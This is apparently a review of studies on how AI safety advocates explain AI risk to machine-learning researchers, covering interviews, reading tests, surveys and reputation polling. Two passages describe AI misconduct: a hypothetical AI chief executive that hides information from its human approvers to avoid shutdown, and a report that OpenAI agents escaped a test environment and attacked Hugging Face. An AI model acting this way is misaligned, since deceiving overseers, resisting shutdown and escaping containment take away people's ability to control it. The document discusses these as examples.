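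Only 2.3% of the people Arkose contacted responded, or roughly 5 to 12 a week from 200 to 500 weekly invitations. Busy researchers ignore most unexpected e-mails, so the silence doesn't show that they disliked this one, but the feedback leaves out nearly everyone Arkose approached. Several funders told Arkose that it was close to meeting their standard, but it ran out of money and closed. Funders gave its staff little explanation, and one guess from the staff was that funders worried a poor call might make a senior researcher less interested in AI safety.

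The workshops run by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that Gates joined as head of community, have lasted longer. According to *Past Events*, 80 leading ML researchers attended the first Alignment Workshop, in San Francisco in February 2023. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports more than 300 participants. The series continued in London in March 2026 and in Seoul that July. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* openly says the workshop aims to understand and reduce the risks from artificial general intelligence. According to *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio opened that workshop by warning that without serious safety work people may be risking their children's future.

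That sounds like the alarm Hobbhahn advised against, but Bengio is one of the most eminent people in the field and was speaking to researchers who had chosen to come. A PhD student presenting a poster has neither advantage. The growing attendance is also weak evidence that any style of explanation works, because AI improved greatly over the same period. One newcomer wrote in *My First AI Safety Workshop* that the community was "more approachable than I expected".

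### Leaving extinction out of the opening

Two readers on LessWrong questioned Hobbhahn's advice to start with topics other than extinction. One noted that his poster mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" from "more-powerful-than-human" AI, and asked whether that counted as alarmism. Hobbhahn replied that many conversations did reach extinction, usually after other topics, and that his wording mattered. He said people reacted better when he told them there were plausible arguments but great uncertainty among experts than they would have if he had said "We're all gonna die".

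The other reader thought "AGI safety" would be a more honest name for the field, and expected people to keep confusing it with fairness or self-driving cars if nobody mentioned extinction. Hobbhahn thought the name mattered much less than the arguments. He repeated that he advised only against starting with extinction, and said many of his conversations reached the subject "only after 30 minutes of back and forth".

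Half an hour is a long time to stand at a poster, and someone who stops for five minutes may hear about black boxes and leave without learning what worries the speaker most. The wording on the poster helps, but other people who follow the advice may not have a similar poster. Hobbhahn also writes that conversations generally went more easily when he didn't mention existential risk until somebody asked about it, but listeners can't ask about a motive they don't suspect.

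Leaving out the risk of extinction fits badly with his aim of explaining why some people work on AI safety, because that risk is the reason many of them do. The student groups that preferred a milder message in their outreach have the same problem.

There is still a good case for opening with a technical problem. A student who has never thought about how an AI system could get out of control cannot judge a claim about extinction, and the racing boat example gives her somewhere to start. It also tells her nothing false, since reward design is a real problem whether or not it ever kills anyone. Hobbhahn published his method under his own name, and it would still work almost as well if he told her, "I begin here because people stop listening if I begin with extinction". Hidden tracking could not continue if people were told about it. The student can also walk away from a poster whenever she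 likes, whereas the physics professor in Buenos Aires had already joined a programme before the organizers showed her where it was going.

Tailoring the message to a listener's politics is harder to defend. The reader who talked to behavioural scientists reported that left-leaning academics often respond to algorithmic bias and unemployment, libertarians to censorship and military misuse, and conservatives, surprisingly, to extinction. This reader recommended having a range of concerns ready for different people. An academic might be glad that a speaker had thought about her research beforehand, but she would probably be less pleased to learn that he had guessed her politics and chosen which risks to discuss on that basis.

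A speaker can avoid most of the problem by saying in one sentence near the start that some people in the field fear extinction and that the talk will begin with something easier to examine. Steinhardt's introduction does roughly this by mentioning the existential threat as a view that people in the Philosophy camp take seriously. Hobbhahn's report doesn't show whether such a sentence would have driven listeners away, because the opening he found unpopular used extinction as the main reason to care.

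### Old research under a new name

Many of the listeners who asked Hobbhahn how they could contribute were more interested in making their existing topic sound like AI safety than in changing it. He understands why, since a PhD student can redescribe a project without extra work but may lose a year by switching topics. He admits to having done it himself, and advises telling people nicely when they do it. One reader said this didn't sound like wanting to contribute. Hobbhahn answered that some people consider other options more seriously once somebody points it out, but he expected most not to change their research much.

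His method makes this easier. If he introduces safety as a matter of robustness, meaning that a model should behave well on unfamiliar data, a robustness researcher can reasonably reply that she already works on it. The student with the boat could add a sentence about safety to a paper on faster training and run the same experiments. But if the student also tested whether the reward still worked in a longer game, the worry about safety would have changed the research.

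Whether a project is safety research or just old work with a new name depends partly on which of Steinhardt's two camps is right. The Engineering camp considers the robustness of self-driving cars an important safety problem. The Philosophy camp may see it as a temporary problem that more data will fix, and worries more about situations in which people can't provide the right data even in principle. A researcher could therefore sincerely believe that her old topic matters for safety, while an AI safety funder sincerely considers it relabelling.

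Some AI safety researchers would rather judge work by its technical content than by the reasons behind it. Research may reduce existential risk even if nobody did it for that purpose, and Hobbhahn learned useful things from academics who weren't thinking about extinction. On this view, giving research a new label does little harm until the label attracts money or credit meant for something else. Hendrycks helped design a worksheet for researchers to analyse how their safety papers relate to existential risk. Funders can check these analyses, though a determined applicant could learn to fill in the worksheet convincingly.

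### Hobbhahn as judge of his own conversations

Hobbhahn himself judged who had been open, who had been dismissive and which way of starting the conversation had worked. He gives no counts for any of these, and his total could be off by a factor of two. People who stop at a poster that says "questions welcome" are probably more curious than those who walk past. They may also hide their doubts to be polite to a fellow student.

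He thinks his conversations became more fruitful over about three years, but he lists several possible reasons: his explanations may have improved, listeners may have trusted him more once he was a PhD student, AI had become more capable, and he may have lowered his standards. Moving from convincing to explaining could also make conversations seem more fruitful, because a conversation can then succeed without anyone changing their mind. He says the change affected how he felt about conversations afterwards, which is evidence about his self-image.

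He was also judging academics who disagreed with him, and they might have described the same conversations differently. When a reader asked for the best arguments he had heard against AI risk, he listed several, including that AI is just a tool and that progress is slow enough to leave time for fixes. He thought most of the dismissive answers rested on "vibes", but admitted he was "obviously heavily biased".

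His report is more convincing where it doesn't flatter him. He says professors often dismissed him, agreement rarely led to action, and he had relabelled his own work. In parts of the European AI safety community he became known as "the AI safety guy", and strangers sometimes wrote to him out of curiosity. The reader who had spoken to 30 to 50 faculty members over six years recognized almost everything he described, but that reader, like him, was reporting as the person explaining the risk.

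## Interviews, reading tests and surveys of machine learning researchers

Hobbhahn could report only his impressions of researchers. Other people asked researchers directly, first in long interviews and later in surveys of thousands. Their questions touched on whether researchers liked a text about AI risk, believed in the risk, and trusted the people who raised it. These attitudes are easy to confuse, but a researcher might enjoy an essay and think it wrong, or take the risk seriously and still avoid the groups recruiting people to work on it. The studies hardly measured trust, which those groups' reputation depends on.

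### Gates's 97 interviews

In February and March 2022, Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. According to *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 at random from submissions to two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and chose the other five based on recommendations. The interviews were held over Zoom and lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and Gates paid the participants.

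Drawing names at random helped less than it might have because most people never answered the e-mail. Gates later recalled that the response rate was usually below 5%, which would mean more than 1,800 invitations for 92 interviews. Gates thought those who did answer were mostly friendly, sociable people with time to spare. The e-mail asked about the benefits and risks of AI without mentioning AI safety. This kept people who already cared about AI safety from dominating the sample, but participants probably learned only during the call what Gates most wanted to discuss.

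Gates began with open questions about AI's benefits and risks and about the world in 50 years, then asked whether and when AI would be able to do all current human jobs. After that, Gates put two arguments to each researcher and asked whether they were valid:

- Alignment. Highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous. Gates's example was an AI chief executive whose owner wants it to maximize profit, try not to exploit people and avoid running out of money, none of which anyone knows how to write down precisely.
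- Instrumental incentives. Such systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off or limiting them. The AI chief executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it leaves some information out of the memo that humans have to approve.

Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation. But 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both. The analysis counted anyone who ever said "valid" as accepting the argument, which gives an acceptance rate of 58%. If it had counted anyone who ever said "invalid" as rejecting the argument, the rate would have been at most 39%. One person did most of the tagging, without blinding. Gates helped and made some corrections, but nobody checked all the tags.

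Sceptics commonly replied that ordinary development would solve the problem, that testing would catch it before release, that people have alignment problems too, or that no sensible designer would give a system such a goal. Seventeen thought misuse by people was the bigger worry.

Gates also skipped some questions when a researcher seemed unconvinced or frustrated. Only 58 people have a recorded answer to whether the interview changed their mind about anything, and 24 of them (41%) said yes. If everyone else interviewed would have said no, the true share is 25%. Skipping the question was considerate, but it left many of the people likely to say no out of the results. The same problem affects the question about working on alignment, where 13 of 55 people said they might be interested.

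### What people said five months later

At the end of July 2022, Gates e-mailed three yes-or-no questions to 86 of the participants. The other 11 had already given permission to share their transcripts, so Gates didn't need to ask them. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said they had taken new actions at work.

The number of replies may be the best evidence here of how Gates came across. People who feel tricked or badgered don't usually write back five months later. But the e-mail took only a minute to answer, and it also asked whether Gates could publish participants' transcripts, which gave them another reason to reply.

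The 51% is harder to interpret. Gates was asking people whether Gates's own interview had worked, and those friendly enough to accept the invitation may also have said yes to be friendly. There was no comparison group who had spent an hour talking about something else. Gates also didn't ask in which direction beliefs had changed. Of the people who replied, 45% of those who had called the alignment argument valid reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Some of those sceptics may have come to accept the argument, while others may have found the conversation interesting or become surer that the argument was wrong.

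People's stated interest in alignment research was a poor guide to what they did. None of the 12 people who took new action had said in the interview that they were interested, which Gates found strange. Of the 13 who had said so, 11 answered the follow-up, and none had acted. This may be luck, because if each of the 11 had the same 15% chance of acting as everybody else, there would still be about a one-in-six chance that none of them did. Even so, it is a reason not to count expressions of interest as outcomes.

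Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, looked for what predicted whether an interview would have a lasting effect on a researcher. Neither accepting the arguments nor expecting AGI soon did. The best predictor was whether researchers said during the interview that they had changed their minds, which had a correlation of 0.49 with later reporting a lasting effect. Gates recommends asking about this as a "litmus test". But researchers gave both answers to the same interviewer, and someone eager to please would say yes both times.

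The interviews also can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the person making them. Gates attributed some of the interviews' success to being friendly, knowing the subject and having a post at Stanford, and compared the interviews to therapy, where the relationship affects how open people are, whatever the quality of the arguments. Gates (2022), in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, also worried that young effective altruists imagine researchers as "a crowd of young, influenceable proto-EAs". Gates thought that established researchers have worked out their own view of the world and change it only through a real exchange. Gates had just done almost a hundred of these calls, and published this advice to recruiters in the same month as Hawking's post.

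### The reading test

That December Gates and a colleague published a small test, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). About 28 randomly selected authors from the NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences rated eight introductions to AI safety from 1 to 7 on how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

Steinhardt, Gates and Bowman had each produced one of the introductions. The others were by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI; Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher; and Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who both worked at Open Philanthropy at the time. The table gives the combined ranking of the introductions and the order in which everyone read them.

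| Rank | Introduction | Place in reading order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* (first posts) | 3 |
| 2 | Gates, talk on what researchers think of AI risk | 7 |
| 3 | Bowman, essay urging NLP researchers to engage with AI safety | 1 or 2 |
| 4 | Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | 8 |
| 5 | Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 1 or 2 |
| 6 | Christiano, talk on current alignment work | 6 |
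| 7 | Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | 5 |
| 8 | Carlsmith, talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI | 4 |

In written comments, readers commonly said that they wanted to hear from AI researchers and disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. They also asked for realistic rather than speculative writing, and for empirical evidence. Effective altruists tended to like the three lowest-ranked introductions, and Gates and the colleague also thought them excellent. Recruiters who chose readings by their own taste would therefore have chosen badly for this audience.

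### How much the ranking can bear

One commenter checked whether the gap between the top two could be due to chance. On the question about liking, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4, from 29 ratings each. Both averages had a standard error of 0.2, which is roughly how far an average from a sample this size tends to stray by chance. The standard error of the gap is the square root of 0.2² + 0.2², or about 0.28. Dividing the gap of 0.3 by 0.28 gives a t-score of about 1.06 and a p-value of about 0.29. If ML researchers in general liked the two equally, a test like this would still show a gap at least this big about 29% of the time, so the ratings don't establish which of the two they liked more.

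This calculation is rough because it treats the ratings as coming from two separate groups of 29, when the same people rated everything. A generous reader raises both averages without affecting the gap, so the test should use the difference between each person's two scores. How much this changes the result depends on how strongly the two scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap would fall to 0.2, giving a t-score of 1.5 and a p-value of about 0.15. With a correlation of 0.8, the p-value would be around 0.03, which would be some evidence that Steinhardt's lead is real.

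Rounding adds to the uncertainty. A gap of 0.3 between rounded averages could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4, and each standard error anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so even the simple t-score could lie between about 0.6 and 1.9. The individual ratings are public, so someone could redo the calculation properly. Gates looked for a suitable test but couldn't work out how to handle three answers per reading, and published plain summaries.

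By the simple method, an introduction would need to average about 5.1 or lower for the test to distinguish it from Steinhardt's. The lowest-rated introductions may well have scored that low. But eight introductions make 28 pairs, and at the usual threshold of 5%, one or two of them would look different by chance even if researchers liked all eight introductions equally.

Even a gap too big to be chance might have little to do with how well each introduction explained the risk. Everyone read the introductions in the same order, and the whole set took about three and a half hours. Carlsmith, Cotra and Christiano came one after another in the middle, when readers may already have been tired or bored. Or readers may have judged Carlsmith more harshly because he came straight after Steinhardt, whose essays make much gentler claims. Giving each reader a random order would have taken almost no extra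 work and dealt with this.

Readers also knew who had written each piece. One commenter suggested swapping the names, so that Cotra's essay appeared under a well-known ML researcher's name. The commenter suspected that people call an argument deep if they respect its author and "speculative" if they don't. Gates agreed that status mattered but doubted there would be time, money or enough willing researchers to test it. The readers' opinions of Gates's own talk are harder to trust, since they knew that Gates was running the survey and hadn't paid them yet, though Gates pointed out that they had been happy to criticize.

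Much of the ranking could also reflect how mild the claims were. Steinhardt's posts spend little time on AI risk, and another commenter remarked that an article on a different subject could have won. A researcher can agree that larger models behave in new ways without having an opinion on extinction. Gates's talk is a partial exception because it came second despite dealing with catastrophic risk throughout. In it, Gates reports what other researchers said about the arguments, so sceptical viewers hear objections from people like themselves.

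The test mostly measured how much readers liked what they read. Nobody asked them whether they had changed their minds, which several commenters thought was the question that mattered. One person found the approach suspicious because it seemed to assume that the arguments were right and only the framing needed work. Another worried about picking arguments because they are convincing rather than because they are true, since people with a bad case could do the same. A recruiter who chose readings only by their ratings would come close to using a pressure tactic, even if the readings were entirely accurate.

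### Familiarity and concern

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people about their knowledge of AI safety, their objections to it and their reactions to a short text. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field e-mailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and about 10% answered. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from ERA, the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Field wrote the survey's statements after having a language model collect the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

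The people who knew least about AI safety tended to worry least. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. People more familiar with the term were slightly less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" (the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion). The link looks stronger for "scalable oversight", which covers ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that term, 15% thought we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others.

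Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research more than from disagreeing with it. Recruiters would like this to be true, because it would mean that more explaining will help. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so concern could lead to familiarity. Safety researchers also averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale for the statement that the risks are overstated, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. If the safety researchers knew the vocabulary well and most others barely did, this difference alone could produce a correlation of around −0.2 between familiarity and agreement with the statement, even if familiarity made no difference among other researchers.

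A much larger 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research project that polls AI researchers, shows the same kind of link. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that people who had thought more about human-level AI and its effects on society were more concerned about existential risk. This makes it less likely that a handful of safety researchers explain the whole pattern, but it doesn't show whether the thinking or the concern came first.

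Many respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but that figure is too low. The detailed answers show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it. Yet 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% agreed that people overstate those risks, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. These views are consistent, because a risk can be overstated and still warrant researchers' concern.

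Field also ran the nearest thing to an experiment on persuasion. Each participant read one of four passages, which the survey software assigned at random:

- Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, from the 2022 reading test
- an older warning by Bill Joy about technology in general
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction, as a baseline

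Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance, and the alarming passage had about the same effect as the *WIRED* article. Participants found Russell's passage the most plausible. It had ranked fifth of eight in the 2022 test, so a text's ranking depends partly on which other texts are included.

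The test was too small to show whether the small shifts are a sign that people hold firm and coherent worldviews, as Field believes. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Given how widely their answers varied, comparing the groups' ratings afterwards could reliably detect only a difference of about one point on a five-point scale. Comparing each person's change would be more sensitive, but would probably still have missed a useful shift of a quarter of a point. The passages also took less than five minutes to read, and few people revise their view of the future that quickly. Some of the written comments could have been written in 2022, such as one participant's complaint of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

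### Larger surveys, and what has changed since 2022

AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at top AI venues four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and 10% replied. The median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, up from 5% in 2023. A quarter of respondents put it at 25% or more.

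Small changes in wording can greatly alter such answers. The same respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2098. A change between two rounds with the same wording is therefore more informative than any single figure. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. The paper on the 2023 round, co-written by Korzekwa, found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring for groups that AI Impacts could identify from public information, but that information doesn't show how worried each researcher was about AI, which may still have affected who responded.

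A team at University College London surveyed 4,260 authors of AI preprints in the summer of 2024, with a response rate of 7.6%, for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, so up to 7% gave an answer close to the recruiters' main concern.

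O'Donovan and colleagues criticize AI Impacts for asking researchers to forecast a catastrophe, which they think hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. But the two results are compatible. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance this century and still worry most about fake videos at the next election. AI Impacts asks for the probability of a catastrophe it names, so even researchers who rarely think about extinction give one. The London team asked each researcher for a single worry, so its result leaves out any others they have. A recruiter who quotes only the 10% exaggerates how much researchers think about extinction, while a critic who quotes only the 3% understates how likely they think it is.

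The London team also points out that scientists have often blamed public mistrust on ignorance, an explanation that social research has found to be flawed. Field gives the same type of explanation for researchers' scepticism.

Gates's interviews and the reading test are now mostly of historical interest, because both took place before or just after the release of ChatGPT. In 2022, only 41% of Gates's participants had heard of AI alignment, and 22% thought AGI would never happen. By the time of Field's survey, 70% of the academics knew at least a little about the alignment problem. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on a poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, reports that 4% think AGI is impossible and 22% think it already exists. The poll, by the news site Cybernews, was small and used its own definition of AGI, so the exact figures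 matter less than the size of the change.

One of the sceptics' replies in 2022 was that testing would catch problems before anyone released a system. Later events also weakened that reply. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and then attacked Hugging Face. A sceptic could fairly answer that the test did reveal the problem, but it was no longer safe to assume that a test would contain it.

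Recruiters can't take credit for much of this shift, because AI was improving over the same period. Gates found that researchers rarely worried about AGI unless they expected it to arrive. Between 2023 and 2024, the forecast date for AGI in AI Impacts' survey moved five years closer and the median risk estimate doubled.

### Trust in the people

None of these studies asked researchers what they thought of the people who run AI safety groups, courses or workshops. The closest question was in Field's survey, where 17% agreed that "safety work often slows important progress and wastes time". On average, the roughly 18 people from industry rejected this statement more firmly than the safety researchers did. This suggests a favourable view of safety work, but many companies have their own safety teams, and an engineer who respects her company's team may still avoid people who approach her with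 leaflets at a conference.

The complaints in the reading test suggest a more specific problem. Readers wanted to hear from AI researchers, so they cared about who was making the argument as well as what it said. This supports having ML researchers explain the risk, but only as a way to get other researchers to listen. A researcher might read Steinhardt's essays because she respects his work and remain just as suspicious of the movement that recommended them.

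### A trial that would compare pressing with explaining

No study described here compares recruiters who pressure people with recruiters who don't. Surveying an audience before and after an event would not be enough, because people who attend events about AI risk differ too much from the researchers who stay away. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at one such event at Harvard put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50% before it started.

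In a better trial, a university survey team with no ties to AI safety groups would invite ML researchers to a paid conversation about the future of AI. The team would randomly assign those who accept to one of three conversations of equal length.

1. Explaining. The speaker says at the start why some people fear extinction, answers objections or admits to having no answer, and ends without asking for anything.
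2. Pressing. The speaker makes the same claims with the same evidence, but has a rehearsed reply to each objection, stresses how little time is left and asks for a commitment before the call ends.
3. Comparison. The speaker discusses the participant's own research and doesn't bring up AI risk.

Every speaker would hold all three kinds of conversation, so that a charming speaker couldn't make one method look better. Listeners who didn't know the assignments would check recordings to see whether speakers had applied pressure when they were supposed to. The pressure would have to be mild, and the team would explain everything to participants at the end so that no one felt used.

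Someone other than the speaker would send the questions, once after a week and again after six months. The questions would cover whether the conversation was worth participants' time, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and how much they trust the speaker. To measure trust, the team could ask whether participants felt free to disagree, whether they thought the speaker would have told them about opposing evidence, and whether they would send one of their own students to the speaker. Compared with not pressing, pressing participants might well lead to higher estimates of the risk after a week but less trust after six months.

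The table shows roughly how many people each comparison would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For trust, it assumes that answers vary about as much as the liking scores in the reading test.

| Measure | Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 0.5 points | 75 |
| Trust, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 0.3 points | 200 |
| New action at work | 10% against 15% | 680 |
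| Reply to an invitation | 3% against 5% | 1,500 |

Three groups of 200 would require 600 conversations, almost twice as many as Arkose held in a year and a half. At a 5% response rate, the team would have to invite about 12,000 researchers, well below the number AI Impacts wrote to in 2024. The project would be large for one organization but not for the funders of AI safety recruiting.

The test in the last row of the table would be much cheaper because it needs no conversations. A team could e-mail 3,000 researchers an invitation to a workshop. Half of the e-mails would name the AI safety group behind it, and half would name only the university department hosting it. Both versions would have to be true, and everyone who replied would learn who was organizing the workshop before deciding whether to come. If fewer people replied to the e-mails that named the group, that would be evidence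 about its reputation that includes people who never answer surveys about AI risk.

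## What outsiders think of the recruiters

The surveys of students and the general public described below measured whether people had heard of EA and whether they liked it. None included questions about how EA or AI safety recruiters had treated them. Most of the surveys come from Rethink Priorities, the research organization whose employee had complained that effective altruists mistake their friends' opinions for everyone's. Rethink Priorities has designed surveys with CEA, so it is closer to the movement than a commercial pollster.

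### How many people know what EA is

Asking people whether they have heard of EA gives a number that is far too high. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* discusses a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 people in which 22% said they were familiar with EA. Many people recognize the two words and assume they know the term. In Rethink Priorities' own polling, 8% of US adults claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers made up.

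Rethink Priorities asks people who think they understand the term "effective altruism" to explain it in their own words. An answer passes the permissive standard if it hints at some of the core ideas. It passes the stringent standard if it clearly refers to something like doing the most good through charity or careers, or to people associated with the movement or its scandals.

| Survey of US adults | Sample | Claim to have heard of EA | Permissive standard | Stringent standard |
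|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | Not given | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 4,890 | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | About 5,600 | 12% | 1–2% | About 1% or less |

The first row comes from *How many people have heard of effective altruism* and the second from *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*. The last two come from the first and second waves of Pulse, a repeated survey that used the same standards and description of EA both times. That makes them the safest pair to compare, and they show no reliable change in awareness.

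The pattern across the whole table could mean that EA became less well known after FTX made headlines, but it could also reflect stricter judging of people's explanations or a different mix of respondents. Rethink Priorities considered its October 2023 results roughly in line with those of 2022 and warned that small changes are hard to detect when so few people know the term.

YouGov also found that 81% of people who said they were familiar with EA approved of it. But if only about 3% of Americans had really heard of EA, roughly six in seven of those who claimed familiarity were responding only to its pleasant-sounding name.

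Awareness was a little higher at leading universities. In April 2022, 4.1% of students at the top 50 met the stringent standard, compared with 2.8% of all students. At the higher rate, about 400 students on a campus of 10,000 could clearly explain EA, and some of them would have learned about it from a podcast or a newspaper. Later work by Rethink Priorities suggested that average awareness at elite American universities could be above 10%, which would still leave most students with no opinion of the local group.

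### Opinion after FTX

*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) reports on a survey of students on several campuses that ran from November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, until February 2023. Of the 233 students who had encountered EA, only 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, when asked what EA means or where they had first heard of it. The post concludes that the collapse hadn't affected attitudes very much.

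A reader objected that these questions would miss most of the damage. A student who heard about EA from a friend in 2021, and thought less of it after the collapse, would truthfully name the friend. The reader suggested asking students what, if anything, worried them about EA or put them off. This question would also have let them complain about recruiting.

The same post reports that university organizers rated their worry about their group's reputation on campus at 3.8 out of 10 in May 2023. Only two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect. These answers reflect organizers' impressions of what outsiders thought. The impressions may well have been accurate, but critics had already explained why organizers would be among the last to hear negative views.

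The national surveys found a clearer link between FTX and dislike of EA, although it rests on very few people. In the first wave of Pulse, described in *Pulse 2024*, only 39 respondents met the stringent standard. Of these, 51% felt positive about EA and 38% felt negative. All nine respondents who mentioned FTX in their explanations felt negative, and they gave more than half of the negative answers. Without these nine, the split would be about 67% positive and 20% negative, ignoring the survey's weighting.

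Among people who met the stringent standard, 51% felt positive in the first wave, and at least 65% did by early 2025. Rethink Priorities found no reliable difference between the two waves. Only 39 people in the first wave met the standard, so chance could move the 51% by about 16 points in either direction. With samples this small, the results might not show even a large change in a group's recruiting, for better or worse.

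Among people who met the stringent standard, those who had heard of FTX still rated EA lower in 2025, at 4.4 on average compared with 5.6 for those who hadn't, according to the second wave of Pulse. FTX may not explain the whole gap, because people who follow financial scandals may differ from others in ways that also affect their opinion of EA. Public awareness of FTX had fallen from 19% to 16% in about half a year. If people keep forgetting about it, opinion of EA could improve even if recruiters do nothing.

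People's behavior changed more visibly than their stated opinions. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (AnonymousEAForumAccount, 2023) gathered figures on donations, giving pledges, newsletter subscriptions and use of the movement's websites, and found a clear and sizable deterioration after the collapse. These figures mostly describe people already close to EA. They can therefore be consistent with the smaller change in stated opinions, since outsiders had little opinion of EA to revise and supporters had much more confidence to lose.

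Leong (2024), in *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?*, asked organizers whether they had seen a decline. An organizer in the Netherlands replied that about 291 people completed introductory fellowships at Dutch university groups in 2022 and about 212 in 2023, a fall of 27%. He had heard from other organizers that interest in EA programmes was much lower, while interest in AI safety programmes was high. The count excluded students who took an AI safety course, so part of the fall may come from students choosing those courses instead. Leong attributed part of the decline in Sydney to students coming to campus less since the pandemic.

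### People who had never heard of EA

The Pulse surveys reliably detected a change in opinion of EA only among people who hadn't heard of it before. At the end of each survey, Rethink Priorities described EA to them as "a philosophy and a community" that uses evidence to find the best ways of doing good and mostly supports work on global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI, using identical wording in both waves.

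| Reaction to the description | July–September 2024 | February–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 64% | 57% |
| Neutral | 27% | 36% |
| Negative | 9% | 7% |

The share of people who responded positively fell from 73% to 67% among Democrats and from 59% to 50% among Republicans. Rethink Priorities calls the overall shift small and doesn't identify a cause. Recruiters can't have caused it, because these people had never heard of the movement, but it could have come from a change in how Americans felt about AI, charity or foreign aid.

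People's opinion of a description of EA can therefore fall by seven points in about six months for reasons unrelated to recruiting. If a campus group had introduced new rules for its organizers in autumn 2024 and polled students the following spring, it might have concluded that the rules had lowered students' opinion of EA.

### A reporter at Stanford

In July 2023 the Washington Post published a report on campus AI safety groups, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). It follows Gabriel Mukobi, who joined Stanford's EA club, came to take AI risk seriously, and in summer 2022 helped start a separate group, Stanford AI Alignment. By the time of the report, similar groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe.

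The reporter noticed several things that recruiters would call reforms. Mukobi's group ran a seminar for course credit and had taken about 100 students through its discussions, and student leaders in general could use the AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum. But the reporter presented the group as a new branch of EA recruiting and pointed out that Mukobi didn't mention EA or longtermism in the e-mail advertising the seminar to students. The e-mail did warn of "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment", so he was open about the subject but left out the movement that had introduced him to it. Readers who already distrust EA may see this separation as concealment.

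When Mukobi announced the group, he wrote that it would "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" because of the "reputational hazards" of the field. He also planned to "funnel" the most promising students onward, using a word that CEA was warning organizers against at about that time. Avoiding sceptical professors may have spared the group some embarrassment, but it also meant hearing less from the people best able to criticize it.

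The report includes many of the old accusations. Critics say that claims about existential risk can sound closer to religion than to research, and when the reporter told Mukobi that some people find the movement cultish, he said he understood the concern. The report also discusses money at length, including pay of up to $80,000 for undergraduate leaders, $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 a year for a group's expenses. These are maximums, and most funded organizers worked part-time for much less, which the report doesn't mention.

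The report doesn't mention scripts, secret records or guilt. Nobody in it describes an organizer pressing them, though Mukobi is the only student it quotes. The reporter found him patient and more measured in conversation than in his e-mails, which is the closest the report comes to judging how he treats people. The reporter also noted that the Global Challenges Project tells visitors to its website that they are right to be sceptical.

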